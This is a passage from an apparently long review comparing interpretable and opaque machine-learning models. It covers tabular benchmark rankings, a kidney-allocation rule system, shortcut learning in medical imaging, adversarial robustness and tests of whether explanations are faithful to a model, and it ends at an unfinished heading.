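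*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full 99-entry leaderboard as it stood in October 2026. Foundation models take the first ten places, LightGBM comes 25th and the best EBM entry comes 58th.

| Method | Type | Elo, all data | Elo, classification | Improvability, classification | Elo, regression | Improvability, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 1,920 | 5.7% | 2,395 | 0.7% |
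| LimiX-2 | Foundation model | 1,948 | 1,929 | 4.1% | 2,269 | 1.0% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 1,416 | 19.3% | 1,515 | 10.6% |
| XGBoost, tuned and ensembled | Boosted trees | 1,359 | 1,365 | 20.1% | 1,444 | 11.1% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | Additive model | 1,254 | 1,302 | 22.1% | 1,150 | 16.4% |
| XGBoost, default settings | Boosted trees | 1,209 | 1,225 | 23.1% | 1,212 | 14.1% |
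| Random forest, default settings | Averaged trees | 1,000 | 1,000 | 31.4% | 1,000 | 17.8% |
| Linear, tuned and ensembled | Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 32.1% | 435 | 38.7% |

On classification, the 114 points between tuned LightGBM and the EBM imply that LightGBM wins about 66% of the time. The margins are small, however. On a hypothetical dataset where the best possible AUC is 0.92 and each method has its average improvability, LightGBM would score 0.901 and the EBM 0.897. Untuned XGBoost does slightly worse on average than a tuned EBM. For this sort of data, Rudin's claim of little or no difference from boosted trees holds up fairly well.

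Foundation models are more accurate than the EBM. On the same imaginary dataset, Kumo-Tabular scores 0.915 and LimiX-2 0.917, about two points higher than the EBM, and their Elo lead implies that they beat it on some 97% of datasets. This also affects the Rashomon argument. Rudin measures the margin ε from the accuracy of boosted trees, but if someone builds a more accurate opaque model, the limit tightens and a readable model can drop out of the set even though its own accuracy hasn't changed. LightGBM has an error of 0.099, so a margin of 0.01 puts the limit at 0.109, and the EBM is inside the set with an error of 0.103. If Kumo-Tabular is the best model, with an error of 0.085, the limit drops to 0.095, which excludes both the EBM and LightGBM.

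The leading models are still improving. *Seldon TFM family* (Angebault, Atienza and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version of LimiX-2 had reached the top by mid-November, with a rating of about 1,998.

When the task is to predict a number, readable models lose more accuracy than they do in classification. Suppose the best method's typical error in predicting house prices is $10,000. At each model's average improvability, LightGBM's error would be about $11,200, the EBM's $12,000 and the linear model's $16,300. Even untuned XGBoost does better than the EBM. There are only 13 regression datasets, so the ratings are much less certain than those for classification.

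Interpretable models differ in accuracy, so the low scores of linear models don't represent the whole group. Comparing a linear model with a foundation model shows a large trade-off, but much of it disappears if an additive model replaces the linear one. The gap also varies between datasets. On classification, the EBM won 48% of its comparisons with the other entries, most of them opaque. A buyer with one dataset may find no gap, or one well above the average.

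TabArena is limited as evidence in this dispute. It includes no short rule lists or point scores, the models Rudin most often recommends for courts and hospitals. Its best EBM entry averages several EBMs, so a reader would have to study several sets of curves. Without averaging, a tuned EBM has a rating of 1,220. TabArena may also understate how well interpretable models can do, because Erickson and colleagues did no feature engineering, the work of building more informative inputs from the raw ones. They say it could change the ranking, and Rudin expects interpretable models to catch up through it. TabArena also splits each dataset at random, so it does not test accuracy under distribution shift.

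The accuracy gap varies so much that a buyer cannot rely on an average to choose a model. Rudin proposes that any organisation introducing an opaque model be required to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The buyer could then see the difference for that task and decide whether it justifies using the opaque model.

### Readable rules for most kidneys

A hospital or agency can use different kinds of models for different cases. In the United States, nearly 30% of kidneys recovered from deceased donors never reach a patient, often because they deteriorate while staff offer them to one candidate after another. Staff can place a kidney faster by skipping candidates in the official order, but this is unfair to the people they pass over. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that recommends when to skip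 candidates. It estimates the probability that someone will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers.

They set the penalty for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order at 1, and for needlessly skipping the order at 0.5. Keeping to the order then has an expected penalty of 1 − p, and skipping it has an expected penalty of 0.5p. The two are equal when p is 2/3, so the system should keep to the order when p is higher and skip it when p is lower.

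Two rule-based models, a single decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest, estimate p. Each gives a 99% confidence interval for p and recommends an action only if the whole interval is on one side of 2/3. For a kidney with a very poor quality score, scarring in more than 20% of its filters and damaged blood vessels, both models put p below 7% and recommend skipping the order. For another group, with good quality scores but some scarring of the surrounding tissue, the tree's interval is 49% to 71%, which includes 2/3, so the tree makes no recommendation. If both models abstain or they contradict each other, a person reviews the kidney. The study used XGBoost in place of that person.

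Pollack and colleagues tested the system on 21,574 kidneys and compared it with using XGBoost for all of them.

| What the rule models recommended | Share of kidneys | Accuracy with rules | Accuracy with XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both recommended the same action | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the decision tree recommended an action | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the rule set recommended an action | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
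| Neither did, or they disagreed | 6.5% | Not used | 70.4% |

Readable rules decided 93.5% of cases. Where the two models agreed, the system did almost as well as XGBoost, with accuracy 0.4 points lower and an average cost per decision 4.8% higher. Over all kidneys, its accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 81.5% for XGBoost, and its average cost was 9.1% higher. This difference matters in practice. Among 2,738 kidneys of reasonable quality that had gone unused, the system picked out 1,920 for faster placement, 159 fewer than XGBoost's 2,079.

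About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14% of kidneys for which only one rule model gave a recommendation. If the system had passed these to XGBoost as well, its total cost would have been about 3% above XGBoost's, and readable rules would still have decided 79% of cases. The loss of accuracy from using an explainable model therefore depends partly on how many hard cases the designers choose to decide with rules.

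The study also provides measured values for a curve like DARPA's. The standard quality score alone, after calibration, was right on about 74% of kidneys, a decision tree on 78.8%, a random forest on 80.1% and XGBoost on 81.5%. Accuracy rose with complexity, but most of the gain came from replacing the single score with a tree, and moving from the forest to XGBoost added only 1.4 percentage points.

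All these figures measure how well a model predicts transplant teams' past decisions, which may have been wrong. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare 113 of the rules with medical research. It suggested keeping 62, sending 43 to doctors and reversing eight. One of the eight would skip the normal order for kidneys with good quality scores but very high creatinine, a sign of acute injury, although recent studies suggest such kidneys often do well after transplantation. The audit was exploratory, and clinicians have yet to confirm its suggestions. But if the agent is right, a model that copies past refusals more closely would score higher on accuracy and give worse advice, and the readable rules made this problem easier to find.

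### Images, speech and text

Rudin's claim that complex models rarely do better applies to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age, income or number of arrests. A single pixel or a fraction of a second of sound means nothing on its own, so someone has to turn images or audio into meaningful quantities before using a simple model.

Crook and colleagues argue that this often cannot be done. Researchers spent decades designing such quantities by hand for images and language, with poor results. Neural networks that learned their own features from the data did far better. People recognise faces and understand sentences easily, but they cannot write down how they do it using pixels or word fragments, and there may be too many relevant features to list. Crook and colleagues conclude that some fields contain "hidden patterns" that simple models cannot capture. Rudin replies that a skilled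 enough designer might build an interpretable model that finds and uses the same patterns. The historical record supports Crook and colleagues, but it does not prove that such a model is impossible.

Hand-made features can still work for a narrow question about an image. In the Korean stroke study, the density rule ranked patients as well as the neural network did. Doctors already knew how a blocked artery changes a scan, and one measurement captured most of that change.

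For wider tasks, Rudin points to prototype networks, which colleagues developed and tested on photographs of birds. During training, the network picks out parts of the training pictures that are typical of a species, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. When it classifies a new photograph, it scores how closely parts of that picture resemble each stored part, adds up the weighted scores for each species, and chooses the species with the highest total. A user can see the matched parts and which of them counted most. These matches are steps in the computation itself rather than an explanation added later. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque networks they are based on.

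Whether this refutes the trade-off depends on the definition of interpretability. A person can check that the network matched a throat to a throat, but the similarity score comes from layers of computation that nobody can follow, so the model is far from simulatable. Rudin acknowledges this and expects to avoid the trade-off only as long as the definition of interpretability stays broad and adapts to each field. Under a strict definition, the accuracy gap for photographs is still large.

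Rudin offers no comparable example for speech or writing text. Crook and colleagues think large language models became fluent because their size let them learn subtle dependencies between words that are hard to state simply. Nobody has built a rule list or an additive model that can summarise a medical record or answer an open question. An organisation that wants to automate such work has to use an opaque model, and any explanation must come from the text the model writes or from a separate method applied afterwards.

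## Does explainability make a model more robust?

Readable models can lose accuracy in a new setting, as opaque ones can. But explainability gives people a chance to notice beforehand that a model relies on something it shouldn't. This works best when the flaw is visible and the person looking knows the subject well enough to recognise it. Explanations and tests on data from elsewhere each catch some failures that the other misses.

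### How a model learns a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. Suppose most X-rays of sick patients come from one hospital and carry its tag. Ordinary training adjusts the model to minimize errors, and using the tag reduces errors just as well as using signs of disease. Neural networks tend to use whichever cue is easier to fit, and a tag in the corner is easier than a faint shadow on the lung. The images held back for testing carry the same tags, so the model scores well. It fails later, on X-rays whose tags no longer match the patient's condition.

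An ordinary test can almost completely hide a model's reliance on a misleading cue. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built sets of 1,000 images in which such a cue, for example background brightness, was tied to the answer. In one version, the cue agreed with the correct answer 98% of the time. It was wrong in only four of the 200 validation images, so a model that used nothing else would score 98% on them, but only 50% on a test set in which the cue and the answer were unrelated.

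### The COVID-19 X-ray models

Early in the pandemic, many research groups published neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learned. Like the published models, the first set of networks was trained on negative and positive images from different sources. The negative images came from a single American hospital, and the positive ones were 408 images collected from journal figures and websites, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis. A second set of networks used images from one region of Spain, which should have made such shortcuts less likely.

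Both sets of networks did very well on held-back images from their own sources and badly on each other's. DeGrave and colleagues report that the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. The networks lost about half of their advantage over chance in the first case and 60% in the second. The gap persisted with simpler models, including a logistic regression, although people could not have interpreted that model because its inputs were 1,024 features from a larger network.

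Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, image edges, and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues checked the maps by editing the images. When they pasted the letter from a positive X-ray onto a negative one, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The opposite swap lowered the estimate for the positive patient only from 99.995% to 98.8%. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect.

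DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. In their own study, however, the outside test revealed the failure, and the explanations then helped to identify its causes. A hospital deciding whether to buy such a network could have stopped after the outside test, but a developer trying to fix it needed to know about the letters.

They argue more convincingly that an outside test can miss a shortcut that also works at other hospitals. In the Spanish data, 58% of images in the positive source were taken with the beam passing from front to back, against 5% in the negative source. A program that detected only the beam's direction would have an AUC of about 0.77 on those images. If another hospital also used that view more often for COVID-19 patients, the program would look fairly accurate there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can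 recognise the view and the patient's sex in images from hospitals they were not trained on.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of a readable model exposing a flaw is the asthma case that Lipton mentions, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. The model would probably have passed an outside test despite the flaw. In the 1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another model, made of readable rules, included a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

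Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The rule linking asthma to lower risk reflected treatment, since hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. The neural network had learned from the same data, so it had probably picked up the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see. The researchers decided that the network was too risky and used logistic regression instead. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model about as accurate as a random forest. The model showed the asthma effect, and an expert could correct that term without changing the others.

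Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care, 20% would die if sent home, and 10% of other patients die. A model trained on the actual outcomes would rank asthmatic patients as the safest. A hospital that used it to choose whom to send home would send them home first, quadrupling their risk of death.

The philosopher Alex John London replies that the prediction was correct for its data. Given the care that hospitals provided, asthmatic patients did die less often, so a model of deaths under current care should give them a low score. Such a model could even help to find other patients who would benefit from more aggressive treatment. The mistake is to use it to predict who would be in danger without treatment. The data cannot support that prediction for anyone, because every patient's outcome depends partly on care that the data do not record. Correcting the asthma term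 therefore fixes only the error that somebody noticed. London concludes that people should work out which decisions a dataset can support, validate the model for those, and use it for nothing else. He also warns that readable models can tempt people to mistake associations for causes.

This is a strong objection to trusting the corrected model, but it doesn't show that readability was useless. Neither a test on held-back patients nor one at another hospital that treated asthma the same way would have revealed the problem, because the predictions go wrong only once the model changes who gets intensive care. A prospective trial, which London recommends, could reveal it, but only after the model had begun to affect patients. Reading the rule revealed the problem beforehand with almost no effort, but only because doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous. With a condition they knew little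 about, they might have mistaken the rule for a discovery.

### Can explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

Researchers test this by planting a shortcut in the training data, so they know what a good explanation should show. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of the predictions to that class.

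They tried three methods: feature attribution, a method that scores the influence of a concept the user names, and a method that lists the most influential training images. When the user knew what to look for, feature attribution and the concept method could reveal the tag and the stripes but struggled with the blur. When the user did not know, no method revealed the shortcut conclusively. Feature attribution also raised false alarms, often highlighting the tag in networks that did not use it.

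Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the classifier relied on a shortcut and participants had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds. The explanations made people less confident, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among participants who had been warned, only those using the concept method rejected it, with a median of 2.

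*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes such a general conclusion. It proposes another way to measure whether an explanation method can detect an unknown shortcut, and argues that some methods may be effective.

A newer approach is to look for patterns across many explanations. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained networks to recognise five kinds of sound. For each kind, they trained one network on clips in which a second sound was always present. They then extracted the moments that most affected the network's output and had six audio-language models describe them. A language model searched the descriptions for recurring sounds, and the system kept those that at least three of the six models had reported. The system did this without being given the second sound in advance.

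In the table, accuracy is the average of two shares: target clips classified correctly and other clips classified correctly.

| Target sound | Second sound | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Sounds the system reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 94% | 87% | Laughter, applause |
| Car | Male speech | 90% | 77% | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid | Female speech | 85% | 58% | Speaking, water splashing |
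| Bird | Wind | 89% | 71% | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog | Clock | 79% | 80% | Barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

Four of the networks had learned the shortcut, since their accuracy fell significantly without the second sound. The system clearly named the shortcut for three of them. For the bird network, it reported only a "continuous sound", which a developer would have to trace to wind by listening to the clips. It correctly reported no clock for the dog network, which had not learned that shortcut.

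This is better than the 2022 results for unknown cues, but the test was easier in some ways. Every training clip of the target class contained the second sound, and the researchers already knew what it was when they judged whether the system had found it. They did not test whether a developer without that knowledge would have spotted the problem. Weaker shortcuts may also be harder to find. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) criticises earlier tests on text for planting only extreme shortcuts, and notes that attribution methods often produce different explanations for the same input.

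An explanation can also give people false reassurance. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study by Bassi and Attux in which heat maps highlighted the areas radiologists considered important, but the data still showed signs of bias. A shortcut such as image sharpness can lie in the same place as the disease, so a heat map cannot show which of the two the model used.

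### Finding and repairing shortcuts by other means

Testing a model on outside data can reveal a shortcut that nobody can see, such as a slight blur, if the shortcut doesn't work on that data. Developers can also test the data for shortcuts before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each check for one kind of shortcut. If a classifier that responds to sharpness can separate positive from negative X-rays, sharpness is a possible shortcut. These tests found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. The tests don't require an explanation of the final model, but they cover only the shortcuts that somebody thought to check for.

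Explanations have a clearer advantage in repairing a model. Delzer and Bender compared several repair methods and found that those based on explanations generally did better. The most consistent one generates counterfactual images, which are altered so that the model changes its answer. An expert, or in experiments a model without the bias, then judges whether the correct answer has also changed. If only the background is different, the image is added to the training data with its original label, which teaches the model that the background does not matter.

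The other methods tested work only if developers know which training images contain the misleading cue. Labelling these images by hand is often impractical, and an automated tool that groups similar explanations worked poorly when the cue was complex or exceptions to it were rare. Because the validation data contained so few exceptions, developers also could not reliably tell which repaired model was best.

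Collecting better data can prevent the problem. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. A hospital's tag would then be much less useful for predicting who is ill.

### Small deliberate changes

Robustness also covers changes that somebody makes on purpose. An attacker can alter an image so slightly that people see no difference and yet reverse a network's answer. The main defence is adversarial training, which looks for the most damaging small change to each training image and teaches the network to answer correctly despite it. In symbols, it chooses the model f that minimises

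average over cases of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ],

where x is the input, y the right answer, δ the change, and ε the largest change allowed to any one pixel.

Making a model robust to attack usually lowers its ordinary accuracy somewhat, and a simple example from Tsipras and colleagues (2019) shows why. The right answer is either +1 or −1. One strong input equals the right answer 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also 100 weak inputs, each equal to 0.3 times the right answer plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak inputs has the correct sign 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary model relies on them. An attacker who shifts every input by up to 0.6, which is less than the noise, can reverse the sign of that average and cut the model's accuracy to about 0.1%. The same attack cannot change the sign of the strong input. A model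 that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, about five points below the ordinary model's accuracy when there is no attack.

The loss of accuracy on real images was similar at first. In 2018 Madry and colleagues reported that adversarial training on a standard set of small photographs reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 95% to 87%, and that the trained network classified 46% of attacked images correctly. By 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues had raised accuracy under attack to 74%. Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that the trade-off is not inherent in such images, because the classes are far enough apart for an accurate and robust classifier to exist, even if current training methods do not find it.

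Tsipras and colleagues also found that training a network for robustness made explanations of its output more readable. The simplest kind of saliency map is the gradient, which measures how much each pixel affects the output. It looks like noise for an ordinary network, but after adversarial training it tends to follow the outlines of objects. In 2023 Ganz and colleagues showed that the effect can also run the other way. They trained networks directly to have more meaningful gradients, and the networks became more resistant to attack.

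A model with a readable gradient can still rely on shortcuts. The strong input in the example could be a hospital tag. Adversarial training would not stop the model from relying on the tag, because the changes it allows are too small to add or remove one.

### Interpretable models under shift

Grote (2023) argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem in medicine partly because it can undermine a model's ability to generalise, and considers interpretable models the most promising remedy. Testing this would require comparing interpretable and opaque models under the same distribution shift. The stroke software provides only a small comparison of this kind, between two products.

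Billa and colleagues provide much more data, but on a narrower question. They tested nine methods for predicting numbers and seven for classification, on 216 datasets. To create a shift in the number-prediction tasks, they left out a quarter of the range of outcomes from the training data, then tested the models on that quarter. This is like training a model only on cheaper houses and testing it on expensive ones. In classification, they changed the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two.

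When predicting numbers, the methods that were most accurate under ordinary conditions, including the EBM, stayed at the top of the ranking. Decision trees fell, although they are among the easiest models to follow. One likely reason is that a tree predicts averages of outcomes in its training data, so it cannot predict a price above the highest one in that data. Linear models that limit the size of their weights performed relatively well. In classification, the methods' results overlapped too much for a clear ranking.

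Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods only with one another, so their results cannot show whether such methods are more robust than opaque ones. They also tested only a change in how common each outcome was, and not a shift in which a misleading cue stops predicting the outcome, as might happen when a model is moved to a new hospital. Their results do show that interpretable models differ in robustness and that the easiest to read is not always the most robust.

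Explainability therefore helps most when a model relies on visible cues that an expert can recognise as irrelevant or misleading. These include cues that an external test would miss because they also predict the outcome in the test data. Explainability helps much less with cues that people cannot see, a change in the mix of cases, or deliberate tampering. For these, a buyer has to test the model under the expected conditions, whether or not it is explainable.

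## How is it tested whether an explanation is true to the model?

An explanation can reveal a shortcut only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model actually does. An unfaithful explanation may lead a developer to look for a fault that isn't there, as the experiments with planted shortcuts showed. Researchers have proposed many tests of faithfulness, but these often give conflicting results.

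### Why there is no answer key

A bank can check a prediction of default by waiting to see whether the borrower repays. To check an explanation of that prediction, it would have to know what the model relied on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who knew this would not need the explanation. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, add that without a way to verify an explanation, nobody can verify a score for its quality either.

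Looking at an explanation does not show whether it is true to the model. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a network that recognises a car partly by the road. A saliency map that highlights the road describes this network correctly, but scores worse if the tester compares it with a box that a person drew around the car. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, 2026) makes a similar point about medical scans. A map that overlaps better with a tumour does not show that the classifier relies more on the tumour. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network.

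Researchers test explanations indirectly. In most tests, they change the input or the model and check whether the output or the explanation responds as it should.

### Removing inputs

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two such tests, deletion and insertion. In deletion, the tester removes the inputs one by one, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output each time. If p₀ is the original output and pₖ is the output after k of the n inputs have gone, the score is the mean area under the curve:

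deletion = [ (p₀ + p₁)/2 + (p₁ + p₂)/2 + … + (pₙ₋₁ + pₙ)/2 ] / n.

A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a lower score is better. For example, a model might use debt, missed payments and income to give an applicant a 0.9 probability of default. The tester removes an input by replacing it with the average applicant's value.

| Inputs removed | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| Debt | 0.5 |
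| Income | 0.8 |
| Debt and missed payments | 0.3 |
| Debt and income | 0.4 |
| Missed payments and income | 0.2 |
| All three | 0.1 |

Explanation A ranks debt first, then missed payments, then income. Removing them in that order takes the output from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the mean area is (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.2)/3, or 0.43. Explanation B ranks income first, then debt, then missed payments. The output goes from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, and the mean area is (0.85 + 0.6 + 0.25)/3, or 0.57. A scores better because its area is lower. In an insertion test, the tester starts with everything removed and restores the most important inputs first, so a higher area is better.

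Deletion can catch an explanation that ranks unimportant inputs at the top. But it uses only the ranking, so an explanation that attributes 90% of the decision to debt can get the same score as one that attributes 40%. It can also underrate an input that has a duplicate. If the application records the same debt twice and the model needs only one of the records, removing the other doesn't change the model's output.

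Some explanations only name a few important inputs, and DeYoung and colleagues devised two measures for these. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's output when the tester removes the named inputs, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only the named inputs, and lower is better. Suppose explanation A names only debt and explanation B names only income. Removing debt lowers the output by 0.4 and removing income lowers it by 0.1, so A is better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only debt lowers the output by 0.7 and keeping only income lowers it by 0.6, so B is better on sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two measures can rank explanations in opposite orders, and that either can also do so with a third measure, infidelity.

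### When removal creates unnatural inputs

Removing part of an input can produce an input unlike any in the model's training data, such as a loan applicant with a large mortgage and no income. The output may then change because the input is strange rather than because the missing part mattered. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if a tester restores an oval patch of a picture on a blank background, the network may classify the patch as a balloon.

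Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour, a network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way still reached 63.5%. Lost information therefore explains at most about 13 of the 76 points lost, and most of the fall came from the first network's unfamiliarity with damaged pictures. A saliency map can thus get a good deletion score if removing the pixels it ranks highest leaves a pattern that confuses the network, whether or not the network relied on those pixels.

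The choice of replacement also affects which explanation wins. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images. Their ranking on deletion changed greatly depending on whether the tester replaced pixels with a constant, noise or shuffled pixels. The same thing happens with a model as simple as

output = 2a + b.

The test used can change which input seems most important. For example, if a model outputs 2a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5, setting a to zero changes the output by 2 and setting b to zero changes it by 5, so b seems more important. But adding the same amount of noise to each input changes the output twice as much through a, so a seems more important. Picard and colleagues proved that, for linear models in general, the best attribution method depends on whether the test sets inputs to zero or adds noise. The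 insertion test gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from highly unnatural images. The replacements that removed the most information also tended to produce the least natural images.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to deal with unnatural inputs by retraining, in a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester replaces the top-ranked pixels, say 30% of them, in every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy:

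ROAR(t) = accuracy of a new network after removal of the top t% of inputs.

If the explanation found the informative pixels, removing them should reduce accuracy faster than removing random pixels. On three large image collections, the basic methods tested, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy maps, did much better.

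ROAR can reveal a bad ranking that deletion misses. Hooker and colleagues made a dataset with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked the 12 useless ones first. Removing these inputs without retraining the model quickly lowered accuracy, which made the ranking look good. When the model was retrained, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

But the explanation describes the original network, while the test measures the accuracy of a retrained one. Suppose a network detects pneumonia from a hospital tag, and a faithful map highlights the tag. Once the tag is removed, a retrained network may learn to use the lungs and be almost as accurate, so the faithful map gets a poor score. More generally, if several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent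 bias linked to the blurriness of the maps. The test also takes a lot of computation, and customers cannot run it if they cannot retrain the vendor's model.

### Comparing predicted and actual changes

Infidelity tests the size of the scores as well as their order. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a prediction of how far the output will move when the inputs change. If φ (phi) is the list of scores and δ (delta) is the change taken away from the input x, then

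infidelity = average over δ of [ φ·δ − ( f(x) − f(x − δ) ) ]²,

where φ·δ multiplies each input's score by its change and adds up the results. Suppose an explanation gives each $1,000 of debt a score of 0.04 and each missed payment a score of 0.1. Taking away $5,000 of debt and one missed payment should then lower the output by 0.3. If it falls by 0.4, the squared error is 0.01. The tester averages this over many changes, and lower is better.

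This can catch a score that is too large or has the wrong sign, but the tester's choice of changes partly decides which method does best. Yeh and colleagues show that plain gradients are the best possible explanation for tiny changes to single inputs, while other well-known methods are best for other kinds of change. A related check tests only whether the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to meet this condition pass automatically. In the loan example, any three scores that add up to 0.8 would pass, even 0.8 for income and 0 for the other two inputs.

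Surrogate models have their own test. If g is the surrogate and f the original,

agreement = share of cases in which g(x) = f(x).

Measuring how often a surrogate agrees with the model can show that it gives different answers, but not that it reaches the same answers for different reasons. Rudin describes a model that predicts arrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate that used race could imitate the model fairly well, and readers would wrongly conclude that the model used race. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, cites experiments by Guidotti as evidence that high agreement is not enough. In those experiments, as the number of inputs grew, rule-based explanations missed some of the inputs that belonged in the rules.

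### Scrambling the model

Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 test changes the model instead of the input. The tester replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and produces a new saliency map at each step. The score is how similar the new map is to the original, measured for example by the correlation between their pixel rankings. If the map barely changes, it cannot be an accurate description of what the network learned.

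Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which produces sharp and convincing pictures, failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of scrambling, so someone who only looked at the picture could easily have missed that the signs of the scores were soon unrelated to the original ones.

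The randomization test can catch a method that ignores the model, but passing it is weak evidence that a method is faithful. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show that random noise scores very well on it, because each noise map is unrelated to the last. They also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its form when only the upper layers of a network are scrambled. If the lower layers already ignore a plain lawn, for example, the lawn stays irrelevant. When Binder and colleagues instead covered parts of the image with blurred patches, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, almost the reverse of the scrambling result.

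Whether a method fails a sanity check may depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the check. A failed sanity check is therefore a good reason to investigate a method, but not enough to reject it for every use.

### Building in a known answer

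Researchers can also create data in which they know which part of the input matters. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) generated series of 150 random values and added a pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, to a known stretch of each one. The two classes differed only in the strength or length of the pattern. The researchers trained networks to tell the classes apart, explained the outputs with three attribution methods, and scored the explanations by how well they located the pattern and by a removal test. The two scores correlated only weakly, and the class with the better explanations on one score often had the worse explanations on the other.

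Researchers who put a known pattern in the data can catch an explanation that points to the wrong place, without needing unnatural inputs. But they don't know how the network detects the pattern. A network might recognise a wave from a single peak, so a faithful explanation would highlight only that peak and score lower for ignoring the rest. Testing an explanation method on a short rule list avoids this problem because the tester can read the whole model. However, a method that works on a rule list may not work on a large network.

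Intervening inside a network gives more direct evidence. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP, a popular method that averages each input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs, on 116 internal features of a language model. SHAP's importance scores had a correlation of only about 0.26 with the measured effect of changing the features, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The scores were not significantly related to the direction of the effect.

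### Testing the tests

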